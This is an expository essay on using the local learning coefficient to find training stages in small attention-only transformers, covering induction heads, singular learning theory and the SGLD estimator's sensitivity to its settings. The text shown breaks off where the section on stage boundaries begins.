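# Tracking the training stages of small attention-only language models with the local learning coefficient

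## The model, the training run and the abilities that appear in it

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that those probabilities fit real text better. Small models improve in a recognisable order. They first learn statistics about neighbouring words, then longer common sequences, then how to copy a pattern from earlier in the same text. Researchers can find such stages by measuring abilities they already know to look for, or by tracking the local learning coefficient (LLC), which doesn't require a list of abilities. The LLC measures how many ways the weights can vary without raising the model's error. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked it through the training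 of a two-layer language model and divided the run into five stages.

### Predicting the next token

Before the model runs, a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It keeps frequent words as single tokens and splits rarer words into fragments. For example, the surname "Dursley" becomes "D", "urs" and "ley". The model uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute a number called a logit for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

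The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, one in a hundred costs 4.6, and an even spread over 5,000 tokens costs 8.5. For $n$ contexts of $K$ tokens each, the training loss of the weights $w$ averages this cost over every position that has a next token:

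$$\ell_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i\le n}\;\sum_{k<K} \log p_w\left(t^i_{k+1} \mid t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k\right)$$

Here $t^i_k$ is the $k$-th token of the $i$-th context, and $p_w$ is the probability that the model assigns.

Differences in nats correspond to ratios of probability. If the loss falls by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens rises by about 10 percent.

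### A transformer without MLP layers

The model is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It keeps a vector of 256 numbers for each position in the context, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel between earlier and later layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits.

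An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. A softmax over the dot products of the query with each key gives the share of attention that each position receives. The head then averages the value vectors from those positions, weighted by these shares, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The query and key weights therefore determine which positions the information comes from, and the value and output weights determine what information is moved. Each layer runs its heads in parallel and sums their outputs.

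A standard transformer follows each attention layer with a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters. An attention-only transformer omits them, which makes it unusually easy to analyse. If one holds the attention shares fixed and ignores a normalisation step, the logits depend linearly on the tokens, so multiplying out the matrices shows what each path through the network contributes.

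Elhage and colleagues did this for models of increasing depth. With no attention layers, the product of embedding and unembedding can express only which token tends to follow which. One attention layer adds skip-trigrams, rules in which the current token and an earlier one jointly raise the probability of a next token. These rules are crude, because a head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay". With two layers, a head in layer 2 can use the output of a head in layer 1, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. They also describe neglecting MLP layers as a major weakness, and this weakness applies to every result from this family of models. Hoogland and colleagues kept the architecture to compare their stages with the structures already found in it.

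### The main run

The language model has two attention layers of eight heads each, a residual stream of width 256, a context of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, truncated from GPT-2's 50,000. It has 3,355,016 parameters, with about 2.56 million in the embedding and unembedding matrices and under 16 percent in the two attention layers. A one-layer version with 3,091,336 parameters serves as a comparison.

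Because the vocabulary is small, each pair of tokens appears more often. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this makes the early word-pair stage stand out more than it would with a full-sized tokenizer.

The model learns a vector for each of the 1,024 positions. In a slightly unusual design known as Shortformer, these vectors feed only into the queries and keys, not the residual stream. A head can therefore use position to choose where to attend, but it cannot pass a position on to the next layer.

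The model was trained on a filtered portion of the Pile, which EleutherAI's *The Pile* page describes as 825 GiB of text from 22 smaller datasets. According to *Dataset Card for DSIR-filtered-pile-50M*, the filter, DSIR, selects text resembling the Wikipedia and BookCorpus2 parts of the Pile. *DsDm* (2024), a paper on selecting training data, explains that DSIR measures resemblance by n-gram counts, or how often short runs of words occur. The model picks up the same sort of statistic early in training, so it presumably learns the phrasing of encyclopaedias and books first, more than that of the web at large.

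Training ran for 50,000 steps with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and also shrinks the weights slightly. Each step used 100 contexts, or about 100,000 tokens, for a total of roughly 5 billion tokens in a single pass over the data. The learning rate stayed at 0.001 throughout, so no scheduled change in it could have changed the shape of a training curve and been mistaken for a stage. Checkpoints were saved every 10 steps, 5,000 in total, but most of the analysis used only one in ten.

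### Statistics of the corpus and statistics of the context

Suppose the model is reading the text "Mr Dursley made drills. The neighbours avoided Mr Dursley." It has reached the second "D" and must predict the next token.

A corpus bigram is a statistic of the training text as a whole. If token $b$ follows token $a$ $N(ab)$ times in the training data, and $a$ occurs $N(a)$ times with anything after it, the corpus bigram estimate for $b$ after $a$ is $N(ab)/N(a)$. After "D", this estimate spreads probability over the continuations of all the names and words that begin with that token, and "urs" gets a small share. A corpus n-gram does the same with the last $n-1$ tokens, so the corpus trigram estimate is based on what tends to follow "Mr D". The weights have to store these statistics. Hoogland and colleagues give examples including "ab" followed by "out" for bigrams, and "P", "y", "th", "on"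 for longer sequences.

An in-context n-gram uses the same ratio but counts only over the present text. "D" has occurred once before, followed by "urs", so the in-context bigram predicts "urs" with certainty. The in-context trigram, based on the earlier "Mr D", makes the same prediction. If the surname were "Dorling" in both places, the corpus statistics for "D" and "Mr D" would stay the same, but the in-context prediction would change to whatever token then followed "D".

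The literature uses the word "bigram" for both corpus bigrams and in-context bigrams, which easily causes confusion. Hoogland and colleagues use it for corpus bigrams, which their model learns first. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where the useful statistics are those of the context. Their models began with uniform predictions, then learned in-context unigrams (how often each token has appeared so far), and then moved abruptly to in-context bigrams. In attention-only models with three heads per layer, they found a further step to in-context trigrams, with long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss between steps. Two papers therefore need not contradict each other if one reports that a model learns "bigrams" at the start of training and the other reports that it learns them near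 the end.

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) avoid the ambiguity by building both kinds into one dataset. Their sequences follow a fixed table of character bigrams taken from Shakespeare, except after certain trigger characters, where the next character is chosen separately for each sequence. They call the fixed table "global", and it is the same as the corpus bigram.

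### The induction circuit

To predict in-context bigrams, the model needs a mechanism that works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. The task is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if token A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, the model should predict B. In the Dursley text, after the second "urs", A is "urs" and B is "ley".

The circuit starts at the first "ley", where a previous-token head in layer 1 attends one position back, to "urs", and adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream. The position now holds information about both tokens. At the second "urs", an induction head in layer 2 forms a query from "urs". Its keys are computed from the residual stream after layer 1, so the key at the first "ley" contains information about "urs" and matches the query. The induction head attends to that position, copies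 "ley" forward, and raises the logit of "ley" as the next token. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

The circuit needs two layers because its keys have to carry the preceding token. Bietti and colleagues compared one-layer and two-layer models on their synthetic data, using ordinary transformers with MLP layers and one attention head per layer. With a fixed set of triggers, the two-layer model predicted the sequence-specific characters with over 99 percent accuracy after their first appearance, compared with about 55 percent for the one-layer model. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head, but it requires position vectors in the residual stream. The Hoogland model has none there, so it can only build one using a previous-token head.

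In that model, the previous-token heads are 1:2 and 1:5 (layer, then head) and the induction heads are 2:7 and 2:8. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies the same model but counts from zero, so these four heads appear there as 0:1, 0:4, 1:6 and 1:7. It also extends the definition of an induction pattern from pairs to longer sequences. After a sequence of N tokens has occurred once, a repeat of its first N−1 tokens predicts the last.

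### The sudden gain in in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) prompted much of the interest in the training stages of these models. The paper uses "in-context learning" broadly, to mean that the loss is lower at later positions because the model has more context to draw on. Elsewhere the term often means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The paper's in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. The score measures only relative improvement, so a model can have a better score than another and still predict late tokens worse.

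Across 34 transformers, the gap between the two positions was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models had neither the rise nor induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models after the change were much better at completing "Dursleys" on its later appearances. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

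Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, so Olsson and colleagues tried two interventions. They altered the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding token, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from trained models and found that almost all of the in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on the induction heads. The causal case is therefore good for the two-layer model. The evidence for large models is still correlational, because the researchers did not remove heads from those models and sometimes had only 15 checkpoints. They acknowledge that the window might mark a broader change, such as the layers beginning to compose, with induction heads as only one result.

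The token counts match less closely between the two studies than the order of events does. In Hoogland and colleagues' run, the induction circuit is in place by about step 17,000, or 1.7 billion tokens, before the window in the earlier study begins.

### Detecting a stage and deriving one

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, noted that, despite the evidence that induction heads exist, researchers knew relatively little about how they emerge. One response is to divide an actual training run into stages by computing some quantity at each checkpoint, marking the points where its curve levels off or turns, and looking for what the model gained between them. Hoogland and colleagues use the LLC as that quantity. Computing the LLC requires no prior notion of an induction head, but interpreting the stages does, since they named the stages with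 the help of scores designed for bigrams, n-grams and induction heads. A boundary on the curve also doesn't explain why one ability comes before another.

The alternative is to derive the stages from a solvable model, meaning a network and data source simple enough that the path of training can be worked out mathematically. Bietti and colleagues partly do this. They freeze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values, train the rest, and observe that the network learns global bigrams first and forms the induction head later. They also show theoretically how a few gradient steps can pick out the right associations from noisy inputs. This kind of derivation explains the order of the stages, but only for the simplified network. The Hoogland run trained every matrix at once, with AdamW, on English text, so it would be informative if the stages came in the same order, but there is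 no reason to expect the step counts to match.

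## What the local learning coefficient measures and how it is estimated

Dividing a training run into stages by its LLC requires a value at every checkpoint. The LLC is defined by the loss in a vanishingly small neighbourhood of a minimum, and nobody can compute it exactly for a language model with 3.4 million weights, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the checkpoint. The estimate depends on the sampler's settings, and for the language model those settings partly change what the estimate measures.

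### The volume law

Take a setting of the weights $w^*$ where the population loss $\ell$ has a local minimum. The population loss averages over everything the data source could produce, not only the training sample. Surround $w^*$ with a ball small enough that no point in it has a lower loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. As the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the volume follows the law

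$$V(\varepsilon)\;\sim\; c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. The law comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models whose weights can vary without changing the predictions. Watanabe's exponent described the whole weight space, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. If the ball contains several equally good minima, the most degenerate one determines the exponent.

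When $m=1$, doubling the tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many nearby weights still give almost the minimum loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes such a solution as more degenerate and less complex. The exponent $\lambda$ is also the number of extra bits needed to locate the low-loss region inside the ball each time the tolerance halves.

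### Exact cases with two weights

For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the weights within tolerance form a disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Its area is $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$.

For $w_1^4+w_2^4$, the region keeps the same shape at every tolerance $\varepsilon$, and its width and height both scale as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Its area therefore scales as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$.

For the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$, with both weights between −1 and 1, a point is within tolerance if $|w_1|\le\sqrt\varepsilon/w_2^2$. When $|w_2|$ is below $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, every $w_1$ qualifies, which gives an area of $4\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For larger $|w_2|$ the permitted range of $w_1$ narrows, and integrating over it adds $4\varepsilon^{1/4}-4\sqrt\varepsilon$. The total is $8\varepsilon^{1/4}-4\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the first term dominates as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so $\lambda=1/4$.

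The multiplicity can exceed 1 even in a tiny network. Suppose a linear network has two layers with one weight each, so its output is $w_2w_1x$, and the correct output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to $w_1^2w_2^2$, and the same integral now produces a logarithm.

| Loss | Area within tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Area at $\varepsilon=0.0001$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |
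| $w_1^4+w_2^4$ | $3.71\,\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.037 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | $4\varepsilon^{1/2}\left(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)$ | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | $8\varepsilon^{1/4}-4\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.76 | 1/4 | 1 |

If a loss is a sum of separate functions of each weight, the exponents add. A quadratic direction contributes 1/2, a quartic one contributes 1/4, and a weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. If the loss were quadratic in every direction, a network with $d$ weights would have an LLC of $d/2$. This would be 1,677,508 for the two-layer language model, and any degeneracy makes the LLC lower.

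### Curvature changes the constant, not the exponent

If the loss is $aw_1^2+bw_2^2$, the region within tolerance $\varepsilon$ is an ellipse of area $\pi\varepsilon/\sqrt{ab}$. Multiplying both $a$ and $b$ by 100 makes the basin narrower, dividing the area by 100 at every tolerance. Halving the tolerance still halves the area, so $\lambda$ remains 1 and only $c$ changes. This is why the published version of Hoogland, Wang and colleagues' paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), advises against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin.

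The LLC can also distinguish minima that curvature cannot. Curvature is usually measured with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the origin, the Hessian is zero for both of the losses $w_1^4+w_2^4$ and $w_1^2w_2^4$, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same when a network is rewritten using a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change stretches volumes near $w^*$ by a bounded factor, which affects $c$ but not $\lambda$. Measures based on the Hessian lack this property, since shrinking one layer and enlarging the next to match can change the curvature without changing any predictions.

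### Degeneracy in an attention-only transformer

Some degeneracy comes from the architecture. In each head, the value matrix maps the residual stream to 32 numbers and the output matrix maps them back. Inserting any invertible 32-by-32 matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the head's output unchanged, so the weights can move in 1,024 directions without affecting it. The same is true of the query and key matrices. Across 16 heads, the total is 32,768 directions, about 1 percent of the number of weights, which lowers the maximum LLC from 1,677,508 to 1,661,124.

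These directions exist throughout training, so they cannot make the LLC rise or fall. Changes in the LLC have to come from degeneracy that depends on the current weights. For example, if the model multiplies some component of the residual stream by zero, the weights that write only to that component stop affecting the loss.

A low LLC doesn't mean that the learned function is simple in every sense. Lau and colleagues give a one-weight model, $f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. At $w=1$ the model computes the identity, and the LLC is 1/2. At $w=0$ it computes the lookup table, and the LLC is only 1/16, because the eighth power makes the loss extremely flat there. The LLC measures how precisely the weights of this particular model have to be set. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that in real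 neural networks this kind of complexity may be closer to the complexity of the function itself.

### From volumes to an average loss

The exponent $\lambda$ can also be found from an average, which avoids measuring a volume in millions of dimensions, something impossible in practice. Suppose we draw weights near $w^*$ with probability proportional to $e^{-a\times\text{excess}}$, where the excess is the loss above the minimum and $a$ is a positive number. If the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the volume of weights with excess between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon+d\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}d\varepsilon$, so the excess of a random draw has a density proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-a\varepsilon}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/a$, so multiplying the average excess by $a$ gives $\lambda$.

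Lau and colleagues reach the same estimator through Watanabe's formula for the Bayesian free energy. They write $a$ as $n\beta$, where $n$ is the number of data samples and $\beta$ is called the inverse temperature:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_n(w)\right]-\ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over weights drawn from a localized posterior, the distribution

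$$p(w)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

The first term favours weights with a low loss. The second term penalises distance from $w^*$, and $\gamma$ is the localization strength. In effect, this penalty replaces the hard edge of the ball in the definition with a soft one. A larger $n\beta$ keeps the draws at a lower excess loss, closer to the limit in which the volume law holds.

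*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes $\gamma$ as the inverse of a variance, so in a direction where the loss is flat, the draws spread around $w^*$ with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\gamma$. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the region should be large enough to capture the volume around the minimum but small enough to exclude neighbouring minima.

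Watanabe proved that the estimator is unbiased as $n$ grows when the neighbourhood has a sharp boundary and $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\log n$. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the soft-edged version has the same limit if $\gamma$ meets certain conditions, but they haven't proved this or worked out the conditions.

### Drawing the weights with noisy gradient descent

To draw weights from this distribution, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent with added noise. Each chain starts at the checkpoint and repeats the step

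$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla\ell_m(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell_m$ is the loss on a random batch of $m$ samples, and $\xi_t$ is standard normal noise, drawn afresh for every weight at each step. The gradient term moves the weights toward lower loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out. The excess loss starts at zero, rises, and levels off once the three effects balance. One then averages the loss over the steps, usually after discarding the first part of the chain (the burn-in). To save time, Lau and colleagues average the batch losses already computed for the gradients.

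A sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step, which makes the method practical for large networks. Samplers that use the full dataset at every step are more exact but far slower.

### Tests against known values

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. The output depends on the product of these matrices, and many combinations have the same product, so the network's minima are highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi had derived an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks. Lau and colleagues randomly generated hundreds of them, with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely followed the exact values. The estimates were also close when they first trained the network and estimated the LLC at the minimum that training found.

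The formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best minima, while the experiments measured it at a randomly chosen one. Lau and colleagues expected the difference to be small but were not certain. Some runs failed because the chains diverged.

SGLD and a slower sampler gave similar estimates on a small network with nonlinear units, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples. In another test, the estimate stayed constant, as the theory requires, when neighbouring layers of a network were rescaled by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. This test required adjusting the sampler's step size by hand for each layer.

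They also trained the two-layer attention-only language model from ten random seeds and estimated the LLC at the end of each run. The ten estimates were close together, which shows that the procedure is repeatable, but there is no exact value for this model to compare them with. The settings also differed considerably from those in the successful tests. For the linear networks, Lau and colleagues used $\gamma=1$, ran each chain for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and discarded the first 90 percent. For the language model they used $\gamma=100$ and 200 steps.

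### Settings and scale for the language model

Hoogland and colleagues used the same values to track the language model through training. At each checkpoint they ran 20 chains of 200 steps, with a batch size of 100 and a step size of 0.001. The published paper lists the localization strength as 100 in both its text and its table, but an earlier draft listed 100 in one place and 200 in another. Estimating the whole curve took about 200 hours on an A100 GPU, while training the model took about six hours.

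The researchers reset the random number generator at every checkpoint, so each estimate used the same batches and noise. This smooths the curve, because chance differences between batches no longer appear as differences between checkpoints.

In theory, $\beta$ should be $1/\log n$. With a million contexts, $n\beta$ would be about 72,000. A multiplier this large forces a step size so small that the gradient overwhelms the noise, and sampling then requires bigger batches and longer chains. Hoogland and colleagues replaced the dataset size with the batch size and set $n\beta=100/\ln 100\approx21.7$. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) also explains that researchers depart from the theoretical temperature because the sampler behaves better.

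Dividing an LLC estimate by this multiplier, 21.7, gives the sampler's average excess loss in nats. The estimate rose by 26.4 during the first training stage, so the excess loss rose by about 1.2 nats. Hoogland and colleagues plotted their repeat runs on a scale from about 75 to 150. An estimate of 100, which is within that range, corresponds to an excess loss of 4.6 nats. That is more than half the 8.5-nat loss from giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability. At the theoretical temperature, an LLC of 100 would correspond to an excess loss of about 0.0014 nats.

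The sampler is therefore exploring weights at which the model has lost much of what it learned, whereas the volume law describes the limit as the excess loss goes to zero. Estimates of this size are also far below the 1.68 million that a fully quadratic loss would give, but this doesn't show that nearly all of the weights are degenerate, because a different $n\beta$ or $\gamma$ would have produced a different number. Lau and colleagues compare estimates only between models that share the same settings, and it is sensible to read the language model's curve the same way. Estimates for the one-layer and two-layer models shouldn't be compared with each other, because Hoogland and colleagues used a different $\gamma$ for the one-layer model ($\gamma=300$).

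### A derivation for quadratic losses

A short calculation from the localized posterior shows how the estimate depends on the settings, though it is not a published result about the language model. Assume that the loss is quadratic near the checkpoint, so that the axes can be rotated to make each direction independent of the others. In one direction, let $x$ be the distance from the checkpoint, $g$ the slope there and $h$ the curvature. The excess loss is then $gx+\tfrac12hx^2$. Let $a=n\beta$.

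The sampler draws $x$ with probability proportional to $\exp\{-a(gx+\tfrac12hx^2)-\tfrac12\gamma x^2\}$. This is a normal distribution with variance $1/(ah+\gamma)$ and mean $-ag/(ah+\gamma)$. The average of $x^2$ is the variance plus the square of the mean. Putting both averages into the excess loss and multiplying by $a$ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,ah}{ah+\gamma}\;-\;\frac{a^2g^2\left(\tfrac12ah+\gamma\right)}{(ah+\gamma)^2}$$

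The estimate is the sum of these contributions over all directions. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the second part vanishes. If $ah$ is much larger than $\gamma$, the first part is close to 1/2, the correct value for a quadratic direction. If $ah$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the direction contributes less than it should.

The table shows the result for three kinds of direction at $a=21.7$.

| Localization strength $\gamma$ | Curvature 50, no slope | Curvature 1, no slope | Flat, slope 0.5 |
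|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −118 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.34 | −11.8 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.01 | −0.12 |

The first two columns should both be 0.50. The value in the last column has no counterpart in the theory, because a flat direction cannot have a slope at a minimum and an LLC is always positive.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

Most checkpoints lie partway down a slope, where the definition of the LLC doesn't apply. There the sampler can find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which makes the excess loss negative. A direction with slope $g$ and no curvature contributes $-a^2g^2/\gamma$. With weak localization, this error dominates the estimate. At $\gamma=1$, a single such direction with a slope of 0.5 cancels the contributions of more than 200 sharply curved ones. Strong localization steadies the estimate during training because raising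 $\gamma$ to 100 makes the error 100 times smaller while reducing a sharply curved direction's contribution by less than a tenth.

At $\gamma=100$, the flat directions together still lower the estimate by 4.7 times the sum of their squared slopes. The smallest change between stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues interpret is a fall of 1.57. If the sum increased by about 0.33, the estimate would fall by the same amount without any change in degeneracy. Measuring the gradient at each checkpoint would show whether slopes of that size occur.

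A saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some directions, causes a different error. With $\gamma=100$, a direction with curvature −1 contributes −0.14. If the downward curvature is stronger than $\gamma/a$, or 4.6 here, the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak to keep the sampler nearby, and the sampler moves away until the loss stops falling.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that applying the estimator throughout training violates the conditions under which the LLC is defined, and they call it "a priori quite surprising" that the procedure works far from a minimum. They note that their estimates were stable when the localization strength $\gamma$ was large enough, and that earlier work on small autoencoders got sensible results the same way. They speculate that the procedure may return the LLC of some other function, one for which the checkpoint is a critical point. Stability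 is limited evidence, since a large enough $\gamma$ would stabilise the estimate on any loss landscape.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localizing term ad hoc and proposes a different measure of local volume. It replaces the loss with the KL divergence, which tracks how far the model's predictions have moved from those at the checkpoint. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum. The measure describes how freely the weights can vary while the model's behaviour stays the same, which differs somewhat from how freely they can vary while the loss stays low.

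The loss is a smaller mismatch with the theory. Singular learning theory assumes independent observations, whereas a language model predicts every token of a context from overlapping beginnings of the same text. Hoogland and colleagues checked the effect on their second model, a transformer trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its context. Estimates with a proper likelihood ranked the checkpoints in the same order as the original estimates and were nearly equal to them in size, except at the last checkpoint.

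### The cost of strong localization

Lau and colleagues warn that a large $\gamma$ can overwhelm the signal from the loss and make the sampler insensitive to the local geometry. More precisely, the quadratic formula shows that when $ah$ is much smaller than $\gamma$, a direction contributes about $ah/2\gamma$, which is proportional to its curvature. Over many such directions, these contributions add up to a multiple of the trace of the Hessian (the sum of all the curvatures), which the LLC was supposed to be independent of.

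The estimate is too low by more in quartic directions. The loss $x^4$ should contribute 1/4, but with $\gamma=100$ the sampler stays within about 0.1 of the checkpoint, where $x^4$ is very small, and the estimated contribution is about 0.007. A quartic term would need a coefficient well above 460 for its estimated contribution to be close to 1/4.

The change happens around a curvature of $\gamma/n\beta$, where a direction contributes 1/4, half its proper value. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) follows models similar to Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, but used much weaker localization than either of their experiments.

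| Model | Steps per chain | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma/n\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 200 | 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 |
| One-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 200 | 21.7 | 300 | 13.8 |
| Regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues | 5,000 | 66.7 | 13.3 | 0.2 |
| Regression transformers, *Dynamics of Transient Structure* | 4,000 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
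| Deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues | 10,000–50,000 | 8,700–72,000 | 1 | 0.0001 or less |

These models have different losses, so curvatures in different rows aren't directly comparable, but the first and last rows still differ by more than four orders of magnitude. The estimator's accurate results for linear networks come from a setting where it counts even slightly curved directions almost fully, so they are only weak evidence of its accuracy for the language model.

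The estimator measures how much the loss rises when one disturbs the weights by a roughly fixed amount. An estimate of 100 for the language model could come from 200 sharply curved directions that contribute 1/2 each, or from three million directions with very slight curvature, and the estimator can't distinguish the two. Either a change in degeneracy or an ordinary change in curvature would alter the estimate.

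Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC estimate with curvature for the regression transformer. The trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian sometimes rose while the LLC estimate fell, and these measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. The estimate for that model evidently reflects more than curvature. But localization was far weaker for that model than for the language model, so we can't assume the same result holds for the language model without a similar comparison.

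### How the sampler fails

Hoogland and colleagues illustrate three ways a chain can fail. In one, the gradient term is too large, so the chain becomes numerically unstable and the estimate explodes. In the quadratic approximation, this happens when $ah+\gamma$ exceeds $4/\eta$. With the language model's settings, that limit corresponds to a curvature of about 180.

If the step size is too small, the excess loss is still rising when the chain ends, and the estimate is too low. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the loss is flat, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. A flat direction takes about $2/\eta\gamma$ steps to settle, which is 20 steps at $\gamma=100$ and 2,000 at $\gamma=1$, so chains of 200 steps are adequate only with strong localization. Following the advice to keep $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 for difficult chains would require much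 longer runs.

If localization is too weak, the chain moves to a region with lower loss, and the estimate can turn negative. Shorter chains and smaller steps reduce this risk, but the sampler then explores less.

To choose the settings, Hoogland and colleagues searched over a grid of values and plotted the running estimate against the number of steps. A good chain levels off at a positive value, and each type of failure gives a recognisable curve. They searched at late checkpoints and then tested the chosen values at earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make the chain diverge near the beginning. Lau and colleagues also compute how often a sampler that rejects inaccurate steps would have accepted the SGLD steps, and aim for 90 to 95 percent. A chain can pass both checks and still give the wrong LLC, because neither shows whether $\gamma$ has hidden the geometry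 of the loss.

### Newer work on sampler accuracy

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) examines whether existing theory guarantees that SGLD samples correctly. The known proofs limit how fast the gradient may grow as the weights grow. In a linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast for the proofs to apply. Other results show that samplers of this type diverge when the gradient grows this fast. Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that SGLD probably doesn't sample the whole distribution correctly and that its success near a single minimum has no theoretical explanation yet.

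They then built a benchmark from deep linear networks whose exact LLC they knew at many points with different degrees of degeneracy, and ran five samplers on models of up to about 100 million weights. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients, was the most accurate. This is consistent with the stability limit, since plain SGLD uses one step size for every weight, so the steepest direction restricts how quickly the sampler can explore the flat ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses the preconditioned version.

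Hoogland and colleagues used plain SGLD for the language model. Re-estimating the curve with the better sampler, longer chains and weaker localization would test how much of its shape depends on the settings. There would still be no exact value to compare it with, because the only known way to compute an LLC exactly is to resolve the singularities of the loss algebraically, which is intractable for a transformer.

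## Five training stages found from plateaus in the coefficient

The size of an LLC estimate depends on the sampler's settings, so Hoogland and colleagues rely on how the estimate changes during training. They keep the settings fixed, estimate the LLC at checkpoints throughout the run, and place the stage boundaries at plateaus, where the estimate stops rising or falling.

### From a noisy curve to stage boundaries

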